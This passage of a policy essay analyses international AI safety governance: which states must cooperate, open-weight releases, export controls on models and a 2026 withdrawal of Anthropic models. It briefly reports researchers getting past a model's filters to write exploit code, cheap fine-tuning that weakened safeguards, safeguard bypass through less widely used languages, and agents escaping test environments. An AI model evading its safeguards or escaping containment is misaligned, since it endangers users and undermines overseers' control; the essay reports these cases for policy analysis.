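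Nobody has measured the 5 per cent, and the assumption that failures are independent is doubtful. Many states might rely on the same flawed safety test, or face the same new model before any of them is ready. If half of each state's risk came from one shared cause that struck all of them together, the chance of at least one failure would be about 25 per cent for ten states and 73 per cent for fifty. If all of the risk were shared, the chance would be 5 per cent for any number of states. The average number of failures would stay the same, but more of them would happen at once. That is better where one failure does all the damage, as with published weights, but worse for attacks on hospitals, because countries that might have helped each other would all need help at the same time.

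The assumption that every state is equally likely to fail is even less accurate. Suppose that only three of the 50 states host a developer able to release a dangerous model, each with a 5 per cent risk, and that the other 47 each have a 0.1 per cent risk, perhaps from a thief uploading stolen weights. The chance of at least one failure is then about 18 per cent. Removing all the risk in the 47 would lower it to 14 per cent, while halving the risk in the three would lower it to 12 per cent. This example supports the warning by Blomquist and colleagues that calls for broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and their governments.

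If training kept getting cheaper, the number of states hosting such a developer would soon rise above three. If ten more states hosted one, each with the same 5 per cent risk, the total risk would rise to about 50 per cent.

### Which duties need nearly everyone

The following table applies Barrett's types to six duties that states might take on.

| Duty | How efforts combine | Whose participation is essential |
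|---|---|---|
| Preventing the release of dangerous weights | Weakest link | States with a developer able to train such a model, or a data centre that holds one |
| Overseeing data centres | Weakest link for large training runs, additive for running models | States with large numbers of AI chips |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Weakest link | States whose companies sell DNA or the machines that make it |
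| Prosecuting attackers | Additive, with a weakest link where a state shelters them | Nearly all states |
| Reporting incidents | Additive, but sometimes only one state can report | Nearly all states |
| Developing safety tests | Best effort | One or a few capable states, with help from others on languages and local threats |

Preventing the release of model weights is close to a pure weakest-link duty because one published copy is enough to supply everyone. Few states currently have this duty because few host a frontier developer. Barrett's fuller scheme, which the research project AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, also includes a category called mutual restraint. It covers goods that depend on states not doing something, such as nuclear non-proliferation. Withholding weights also fits this category, and Barrett considers such agreements hard to enforce.

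*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides countries by the AI chips in their data centres. "Compute North" has chips suited to training, "Compute South" has chips suited only to running models, and "Compute Desert" has no AI chips at all. One lenient host country in Compute North could be enough for a dangerous training run. In Compute South, each extra state that checks who rents its servers makes it a little harder for criminals to rent them, though they can still go elsewhere. A state in Compute Desert has nothing to inspect, so leaving it out doesn't weaken an agreement on data centres until someone builds one there.

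Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by post, often from abroad. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a German company. If most suppliers check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, a customer with bad intentions will look for one that doesn't. Every state with a supplier therefore needs to ensure that orders are screened. A Peruvian screening law would do little if Peruvian laboratories bought all their DNA abroad, but Peru would still need laws about what people do in its laboratories. Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in any country endangers all the others. He expects governments to underspend on prevention, since most of the benefit goes to other countries, and to spend more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves.

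Prosecution works well only if nearly every state takes part. Police can rarely arrest people outside their own territory, so each state that prosecutes attackers leaves them one fewer place to work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general point that no single state can prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks. Even one haven can do great damage if enough criminals gather there, and the scam centres of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos show how large such operations can become. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) cites a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in these centres, many of them victims of trafficking, and another estimate that Americans lost $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. The United States can't raid a compound in Myanmar, and its companies' control of AI models doesn't change that.

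Reporting also needs wide participation, because nobody knows where an incident will begin. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China in late 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost the chance to prepare. Barrett points out that China had no legal duty to report it, since international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The weak link in that case was a large state with capable scientists. An AI incident may be easier to spot from outside, because an attack that begins in one country often leaves traces in others. But if a rogue agent first appeared on a server in Nairobi, Kenyan engineers might be the only people able to raise the alarm while the agent was still easy to stop.

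Safety tests are the clearest case where the single best effort is enough. A test that British researchers design can be just as useful in Chile, and AI Impacts classes the technical problems of AI safety with defending Earth against asteroids, which one capable state might do for its own sake. But states may not share the results. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work requires advanced capabilities or helps to advance them, so a leading state might keep it secret.

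A single state can also miss faults that its researchers are badly placed to find. Ee and Kraprayoon report that requests in less widely used languages can get past a model's safeguards, and anyone with a translation program can take advantage of that. People anywhere could therefore exploit a weakness in Thai. Researchers in the region have already built a filter for Thai text, called Typhoon2-Safety, and Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a joint testing exercise with its American and British counterparts in November 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon also want tests of cyberattacks and persuasion to reflect how Southeast Asian criminal groups operate, which investigators in Bangkok are likely to know better than those in London. Safety tests could be good without this help, but they would miss some faults.

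### Adan's case for including the Global South

Adan made her case shortly before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. At the time, most international talks on AI took place in groups of rich countries such as the G7 and the OECD. She began with three reasons why officials like small forums. Small groups of similar countries agree faster. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so an agreement among them might remove most of it. And rules that a small group agrees on can spread later, as the European Union's data protection law did. More than 130 countries eventually agreed to the OECD's minimum tax on companies, which began in talks among OECD and G20 members.

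Her main reason for including more countries was that AI capabilities spread, so most agreements will eventually fail unless more countries join. She added that countries with a place in the early talks are more likely to stay committed, and can object to terms that would deter others from joining. Leaving them out would also give rivals an opening, and she pointed to China's plan for an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia and India. The countries of the Global South also have expertise, partly because their workers collect and label much of the data that AI companies use. Her fifth reason was ethical. Products and rules from the leading developers' home countries will affect people everywhere, so those people should have a say.

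The argument that matters most for safety is that capabilities spread. Adan supported it with the example of biological design tools, specialised models that help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules. She argued that if one country failed to stop someone from publishing a tool useful for making biological weapons, people anywhere could use it.

The tools in this example need comparatively little compute, as Adan noted, so many countries may already have the means to build a harmful one. The strongest objection to a weakest-link view of AI, that few states host a developer able to do much harm, therefore does not apply here. For these tools, the calculation with 50 similar states is more accurate than the one with three.

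Turning a published design into a weapon is still difficult, because someone has to make and test it in a laboratory, and the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed at much simpler work. A skilled team would have less trouble. Adan's example is therefore a good reason to bring every country with strong biology departments into rules on publishing such tools. It is a much weaker reason to include those countries in rules on the largest language models, which almost none of them can train.

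### Do companies move to states with weaker rules?

A state with no AI companies today could become a weak link if companies moved there. For a century, shipowners have registered their vessels in countries with laxer rules, a practice that Barrett's table lists as a weakest-link problem. The governments behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, also had to make sure that factories did not move to countries outside the treaty.

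OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", the search for the most lenient rules, will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the warning and disputes its reasoning, calling the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. A company has an interest in telling governments that strict rules will drive its business elsewhere, so the warning is weak evidence without examples.

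The best-known recent move is by Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It began in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, under a new holding company in the Cayman Islands. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), only 40 of Manus's 120 employees went along, and the company laid off the rest. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus. The Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and blocked it the following April (Fortune, 2026).

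Manus shows that a small AI company can change countries in a few months, though it did not move to escape safety rules. UTS says that the founders wanted to avoid trouble with American investment screening and sell the company for billions of dollars. The move did not free them from Beijing. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, explains that Chinese officials still claim a say over such firms because their value may depend on Chinese talent, research and data. Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* adds that American limits on investment in Chinese AI may continue to constrain the company.

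DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that Chinese start-ups have been moving engineers and data centres to Singapore and the United States, partly to avoid China's rules on keeping data in the country. Some founders now register their companies abroad from the start. This is weak evidence that companies would move to escape safety rules, because the Chinese rules concern data and national control, and the United States is an unlikely choice for a company seeking to avoid regulation altogether.

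Computing work moves more easily than companies do. Chinese developers who could not buy advanced American chips rented them in Southeast Asia, which is the firmest evidence that controls in one country push AI work into another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that users will also turn to offshore providers and illegal suppliers if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative. This is a hypothetical scenario, but it fits what happened with the chips.

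A comparison with cryptocurrency helps show which AI activities could move to another country. In July 2017 the American securities regulator warned that sales of new digital tokens might fall under its rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that issuers could easily move to Europe in response because they sold tokens online to buyers everywhere. A frontier training run is hard to move because it needs a large data centre and engineers who may not want to leave San Francisco. Publishing the finished weights is much more like selling a token, since one person with an internet connection can do it.

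Laws can also apply to a company that moves abroad. As *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out, the European Union's AI Act covers providers in other countries if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output, and its preamble says this is meant to prevent circumvention. A developer that left Paris for a lenient state would still have to comply to keep its European customers. The threat of losing those customers is weaker against someone who gives a model away and has none in Europe.

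No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters to escape safety rules. That is only mildly reassuring, because few binding rules existed until recently. The European duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies will have more reason to move if governments stop them from releasing profitable models.

### Does needing states later mean inviting them now?

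Adan's argument depends on the assumption that if an agreement will eventually need Indonesia or Nigeria, they must help write the first draft. But the leading states could settle the terms between themselves and open the agreement to others afterwards.

Her evidence against doing so is two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Major economies led the talks on both, and she suggests that both faltered because the countries left out came to distrust them. Neither is a very good example. Secrecy and exclusion hurt both treaties, but the decisive opposition came from rich countries that had taken part. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, a participant from the start, withdrew. The European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in European cities about internet freedom.

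The ozone treaty is a better test, but the evidence from it is mixed. China and India stayed out of the original protocol, which made no provision for paying poorer countries' costs. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after amendments in 1990 added compensation. So a treaty can still work when large states join late. But its members had to change the terms first, which is roughly what Adan predicts when early talks leave important countries out.

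Time matters more in AI than it did for ozone. The minimum tax won the support of more than 130 countries in 2021, eight years after the G20 launched the wider tax project. Open-weight models, by contrast, catch up with a given closed model in months. If officials wait until a dangerous capability has spread before asking other countries to help, people will be using it while governments negotiate.

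The opposite worry is that a larger group will agree only on weak measures, and Barrett has a good argument for it. Two countries that share a polluted lake can hold each other to a cleanup agreement, because each can credibly threaten to start polluting again if the other does. In a large group, that threat is less credible. If one state out of 50 refused to screen DNA orders, the other 49 would not stop screening theirs to punish it, since they would only endanger themselves. They would need some other penalty, such as a trade restriction, and would have to agree on that too.

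Barrett says that negotiators had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to persuade countries to take part, but small and poor countries had little to do with that. The treaty's emission limits applied to only 38 or so wealthy countries, and the best-known concessions, generous credits for forests, went to states such as Russia, Japan and Canada. A state can demand weaker terms when the others can't do without it, and in AI that is far truer of the United States and China than of Sierra Leone.

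The case for early inclusion is therefore stronger for some duties than for others. An agreement to withhold dangerous weights could begin with the few states that host capable developers, and inviting a hundred more would slow it down without adding much safety. But nearly every government has to report incidents and prosecute attackers, and a small group of rich countries is likely to misjudge what the others can manage. A rule that every state must report a serious AI incident within 24 hours might seem modest in London but would be impossible to keep in a country with three cybersecurity specialists. Negotiators should learn of such problems before anyone signs.

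## Could the leading states manage the risk without the others?

Four proposals would make an agreement with most of the world's governments unnecessary, or at least postpone it. The United States and China could make a deal between themselves, or the United States could lead a coalition of democracies. The leading states could keep others from getting advanced models and chips. Governments could also accept that models will spread and put their effort into defences.

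### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost all frontier development. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a CNAS index in which the two countries control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI, and account for all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so if Beijing and Washington both ordered companies to withhold dangerous weights, they would cut off most of the supply. Two governments can also agree faster than a large group can. Each could punish a breach by withholding something the other wants, such as American chips or Chinese raw materials.

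In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading nuclear states, presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament, and nearly every country eventually joined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a proposal to follow the same order for AI, starting with talks between Washington and Beijing and leading to an international agency by 2028.

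Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. Both governments would gain from keeping such abilities away from criminals and terrorists. But the article also predicts pressure in Washington for stricter chip controls to delay China in building its own Mythos. Beijing would see those controls as a breach of the truce the two presidents reached at Busan in October 2025.

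The main difficulty is that each government sees the other as a likely attacker. According to Tech Policy Press, American officials restricted their own companies' models in 2026 partly because they suspected that users in China would use them to attack critical US infrastructure. Persuading those officials to accept even well-controlled access to Mythos for Beijing would be hard.

Earlier talks between the United States and China achieved little. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some on the American side later complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. A few months after the talks, the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Since then the two governments have mostly negotiated about chips,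 although they have planned a new dialogue on AI.

Even a firm agreement among the leading states would only stop their own developers from releasing new weights. People would keep the copies of Kimi K3 they already have, and police in other countries would still have to find anyone who misused them. Developers in France, Canada or the Gulf would remain free to publish any model they could train.

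### A coalition of democracies

On 17 June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, asked G7 leaders to support a US-led coalition that would set international rules for AI. They spoke at a closed lunch in Évian, France, so the public account comes from two unnamed people who talked to CNBC. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a group, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

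Amodei wanted members to have structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components under rules that exclude China. He also wanted them to respond together to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked instead for an international forum to agree on standards for testing models.

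Such a coalition would have real power. If it included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, its members would make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips and the machines that print them. Their police and intelligence services already work together. They could reward a new member with access to models and threaten to take that access away. In an essay published earlier in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposed independent testing of models above a set amount of training compute. Governments could then block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk. If every member adopted such a law, a company could not escape it by moving to another member.

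In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published on 13 June by the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) criticises Amodei's essay. He argues that a biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition, so the rules must reach everyone. He says a closed group will struggle with verification, because inspectors need to see the places where the risks arise, including places the members distrust. It will also struggle to achieve legitimacy, because states are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as possible recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences.

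Ryan infers too quickly that because the harm could be global, the rules should be too. A pathogen released in an attack could reach Kenya whether or not Kenya took part in governance. Kenya's participation would improve safety only if it could help prevent the attack, and it usually could not when the danger lies in training a frontier model. His point about verification is stronger, because even if the members tested every American model thoroughly, Moonshot could still publish a dangerous one in Beijing.

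He also relies on nuclear history, contrasting the coalition with a treaty and an inspection agency designed for rivals as well as friends. But a small group mattered there too. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met privately in London and agreed on common limits for nuclear exports. This history supports a small group of suppliers, provided it includes the main rival supplier, but Amodei's coalition would exclude China.

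Some potential members also distrust the proposed leader. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa on 16 June at which speakers, anonymous under the event's rules, proposed a coalition of middle powers instead. One had recently visited California and said that people working on frontier models there feared the American government was "not a reliable, good-faith actor". This claim is second-hand and unattributed, but the speakers had a recent example, since Washington had halted two of Anthropic's models the week before. Another adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Middle powers would need more leverage to offer an alternative to American leadership.

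### Keeping models and chips from others

Leading states can refuse to share frontier AI without the excluded states' consent. The best-known plan that includes such a refusal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes treating advanced chips somewhat like the material for nuclear bombs. Governments would track the chips and keep them from terrorists and hostile states. Companies would guard their model weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

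The plan relies on deterrence between the great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that rivals can cooperate to keep the technology from terrorists, whom every great power fears, even while threatening each other, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons.

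The plan is firmly practical because a few companies make all the advanced chips and can refuse to sell them. But withholding chips is much better at preventing large training runs than at stopping people from adapting or running a published model. It also depends on countries outside the small group, such as Singapore and Malaysia, which have to help find smuggled chips. Data centres in the Emirates or Malaysia could also become targets for sabotage in a contest their governments have no control over.

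Denying access to models is a newer approach, which the United States tried in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American use of export controls on an AI model itself. They argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home, as China and European states do.

### The Mythos episode

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

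A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, with strong filters against misuse, went on general sale. Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went to organisations in the restricted programme, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from both versions, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Winter-Levy reports in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

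The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the model became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still asking the government to approve Mythos 5 for more partners, including the foreign ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

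The episode showed that an American official can end other countries' access to a frontier model within hours. Allies were not exempt at first, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used the models through large cloud companies also lost access. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, reported panic in Europe and delight among Chinese open-source developers.

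Dependence was not total, however. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and the older ones kept working. Partners still using Mythos Preview may therefore have lost nothing.

Several commentators expected customers to move to Chinese models in response. Among them was CEPA, a Washington think tank, which observed that no country can suddenly ban an open model everywhere. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* made a similar prediction. Switching would also save money. Gordon (2026) puts the price of a million tokens of output at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. None of these writers measured how many customers left.

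The episode reveals much less about safety. The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the order did not block access to any ability unique to Fable 5. But this is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a great deal to lose. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

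Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The order may have sped up that fix, but a private warning might also have led to it. Nobody has shown that the 19 days prevented an attack, or that an attack succeeded because defenders had lost the model. The episode does not prove that denying access is useless, either. Cutting off a model with an ability that no other model has would be a better test, and Mythos 5 without filters may be such a model.

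### Should governments restrict open weights?

The episode gave foreign governments a reason to want models that nobody can withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that if the best models help with cyber defence, a state without them is less secure, and its attackers may still have similar abilities through stolen accounts or open-weight models. Training a frontier model at home is unrealistic for almost every country. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

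They recommend cheaper measures instead. A government could spend between ten million and a few hundred million dollars on its own hardware to run open-weight models for ministries and essential services. It should store the weights itself, because a foreign government could close a hosting service as easily as it closed Fable 5, and it should practise switching to the stored model. They compare these measures with Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because the United States, its ally for decades, could still deny it GPS.

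*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restricting open weights can undermine safety, because without a lawful alternative some users will move to unapproved tools and offshore suppliers, where inspectors see less. The evidence is mostly indirect. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples, which involve hardware and office rules, show that people evade bans, but not that a ban on publishing weights would make the world less safe overall.

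The paper also points out that closed models are vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could change or close that service, though, while Moonshot can do nothing about copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. The paper accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that this gain may disappear without a supervised alternative. It proposes building one with chips that record and report how people use them. Older chips without that function would stay in use for years.

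In July 2026 the dispute reached Washington, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking them to apply safeguards to how people use models rather than to their publication. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and others issued a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and open models take customers from OpenAI and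 Anthropic.

The best answer to these arguments is that a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and three months of testing would reveal it. If the developer waits, honest users lose three months of access in the nine cases out of ten where the model is safe. Publishing at once avoids that delay, but in the tenth case the danger is permanent.

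This argument supports caution before release, but it gives little support to banning models that are already public. Kimi K3's weights were due out within days of the July statement. Once they were public, an American ban would have stopped law-abiding companies from using the model but not criminals, so the signatories had the better case on that question. Their statement is a much weaker argument for publishing a future model that can do what Mythos 5 does.

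The benefit of holding back a model also depends on the developer's competitors. If another company would publish an equally dangerous model five months later, holding back delays the danger by five months. A longer delay requires every developer that could publish such a model to wait too. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for an agreement, but it makes participation essential only for states that host such developers.

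### Accepting the spread and preparing for it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan for the spread instead of trying to prevent it. As each new capability gets cheaper to reproduce, more people can afford it, and stopping them all requires ever more intrusive control. She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can use this time to patch software, screen DNA orders or improve disease surveillance.

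In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can enforce non-proliferation. They think the attempt would make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies, whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means placing many separate defences where an attack would do damage. For instance, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

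With its Mythos programme, Anthropic tried to use such a buffer. On 2 June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In April, forecasters at Sentinel gave 15 December 2026 as their average estimate for the arrival of an open model at Mythos's level, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. Counted from early April, the average is about eight months and the range runs from six weeks to more than two years. A government could hardly plan a repair programme around a range that wide.

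Defenders also need to use the time well. Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking flaws, reporting them to the software's owners and installing repairs, rather than finding them. The 19 days without Fable 5 equalled 5 to 10 per cent of a 6-to-12-month buffer, and foreign users of Mythos 5 lost more time.

Biological threats are harder to prepare for. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. Even this exceptionally fast effort took almost 11 months, and many poor countries waited another year for large supplies. A buffer of six months might be enough to tighten DNA screening but not to prepare hospitals everywhere for an engineered disease.

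Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against relying on denial alone, because repairs and vaccines help no matter who has the model. But their approach depends on more governments than any of the other three. The United States cannot patch a clinic's computers in Lagos or run Peru's disease surveillance. For defence to work, those countries need warnings, money and trained people from outside, and their own governments have to do much of the work, though they don't have to sign a treaty on frontier models.

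### What a small group could handle, and for how long

The United States and its companies can manage much of the risk from closed models alone. Developers can monitor for misuse and close accounts, and in June 2026 the government showed that it could have a model withdrawn. They can also manage much of the risk from agents that escape during tests. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the July intrusion at Hugging Face on OpenAI's decision to reduce its models' safeguards and on poor isolation of the test environment, both of which OpenAI could correct without foreign help. This will remain true only while the most capable agents run on their developers' own systems and nobody steals the weights.

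Washington and Beijing could also delay the publication of dangerous weights, until a developer in another country trained an equally capable model. If costs fall between threefold and sixfold a year, the wait depends on how much that developer can spend:

| Budget, as a share of the original training cost | Years to match, costs falling sixfold | Years to match, costs falling threefold |
|---|---|---|
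| One half | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One tenth | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| One hundredth | 2.6 | 4.2 |

For the largest training runs, a tenth of the cost would be tens of millions of dollars, which a well-funded company in Europe or the Gulf could raise. The table assumes that such a company can buy chips and learn the methods. Distillation or theft would shorten the wait. The leading states could lengthen it by withholding chips. They have that power over the Emirates, which are rich but have accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

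An agreement between the two leading states might extend today's lag of two to ten months to one or two years for each new capability. After that, France, Canada and a few others would have to join. These figures apply only to large general-purpose models. Biological design tools take far less compute to train, so developers in many more countries could build them, and even a coalition of all the democracies would probably be too small from the start.

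A lag of one or two years would be long enough for a government that needs 12 months to replace vulnerable software in its hospitals and power companies. But it would have to learn of the danger as soon as the first closed model showed the ability, when only the developer and its home government might know.

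## Which states take part in AI safety governance now?

In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven main international initiatives on AI, which included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven.

Many of the 118 states that were in none of the seven initiatives have since joined some form of AI governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which every member state can speak. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone, all among the 118, have each signed a joint statement on frontier AI since September 2026.

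Some of this improvement depends on what is counted. The advisory body didn't count the UN's own work, and the General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. If UN activity counts, no member state was completely left out even then. A signature or a seat also doesn't give a government influence over developers or the means to test a model.

### The main forums

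| Forum | Members | United States and China | Legal force | What a non-leading state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Invited states, companies and researchers | Both attend, and both endorsed the New Delhi text | Non-binding declarations | Attend, sign or host |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founded by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | US in, China out | None | Members run joint tests, and others can use the published methods |
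| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Experts from both | None | Vote on appointments and use the panel's findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Both entitled to attend | None | Speak on equal terms |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | US in, China out | Voluntary code for developers | Members negotiate, and others can support the code |
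| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both in | Non-binding principles | Members negotiate, and the presidency sets the agenda |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Both in | Political understandings | Nothing directly |
| Pax Silica | US-led group including Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK | US in, China out | Non-binding declaration | Bargain with chips, minerals or capital |

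None of these forums can bind a state. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the others were rich OECD members. No African state took part, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. The treaty covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

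In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A majority of small states can therefore create a body that a leading state opposes, but they can't make American or Chinese companies open their models to it. On 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the occasion to encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

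In the G20, a lot depends on which country holds the presidency. President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit in Miami. Britain will hold the presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

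The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and data centres, rather than to address model safety. It is relevant to safety governance because its members include several of the states with the most influence over compute. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates would have more bargaining power if they raised safety there than in the UN's Global Dialogue, where each is one of 193 states.

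### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short joint statement in New York on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories left the statement open to others, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later.

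The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a reason for signing that closely matches the four-step argument: the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

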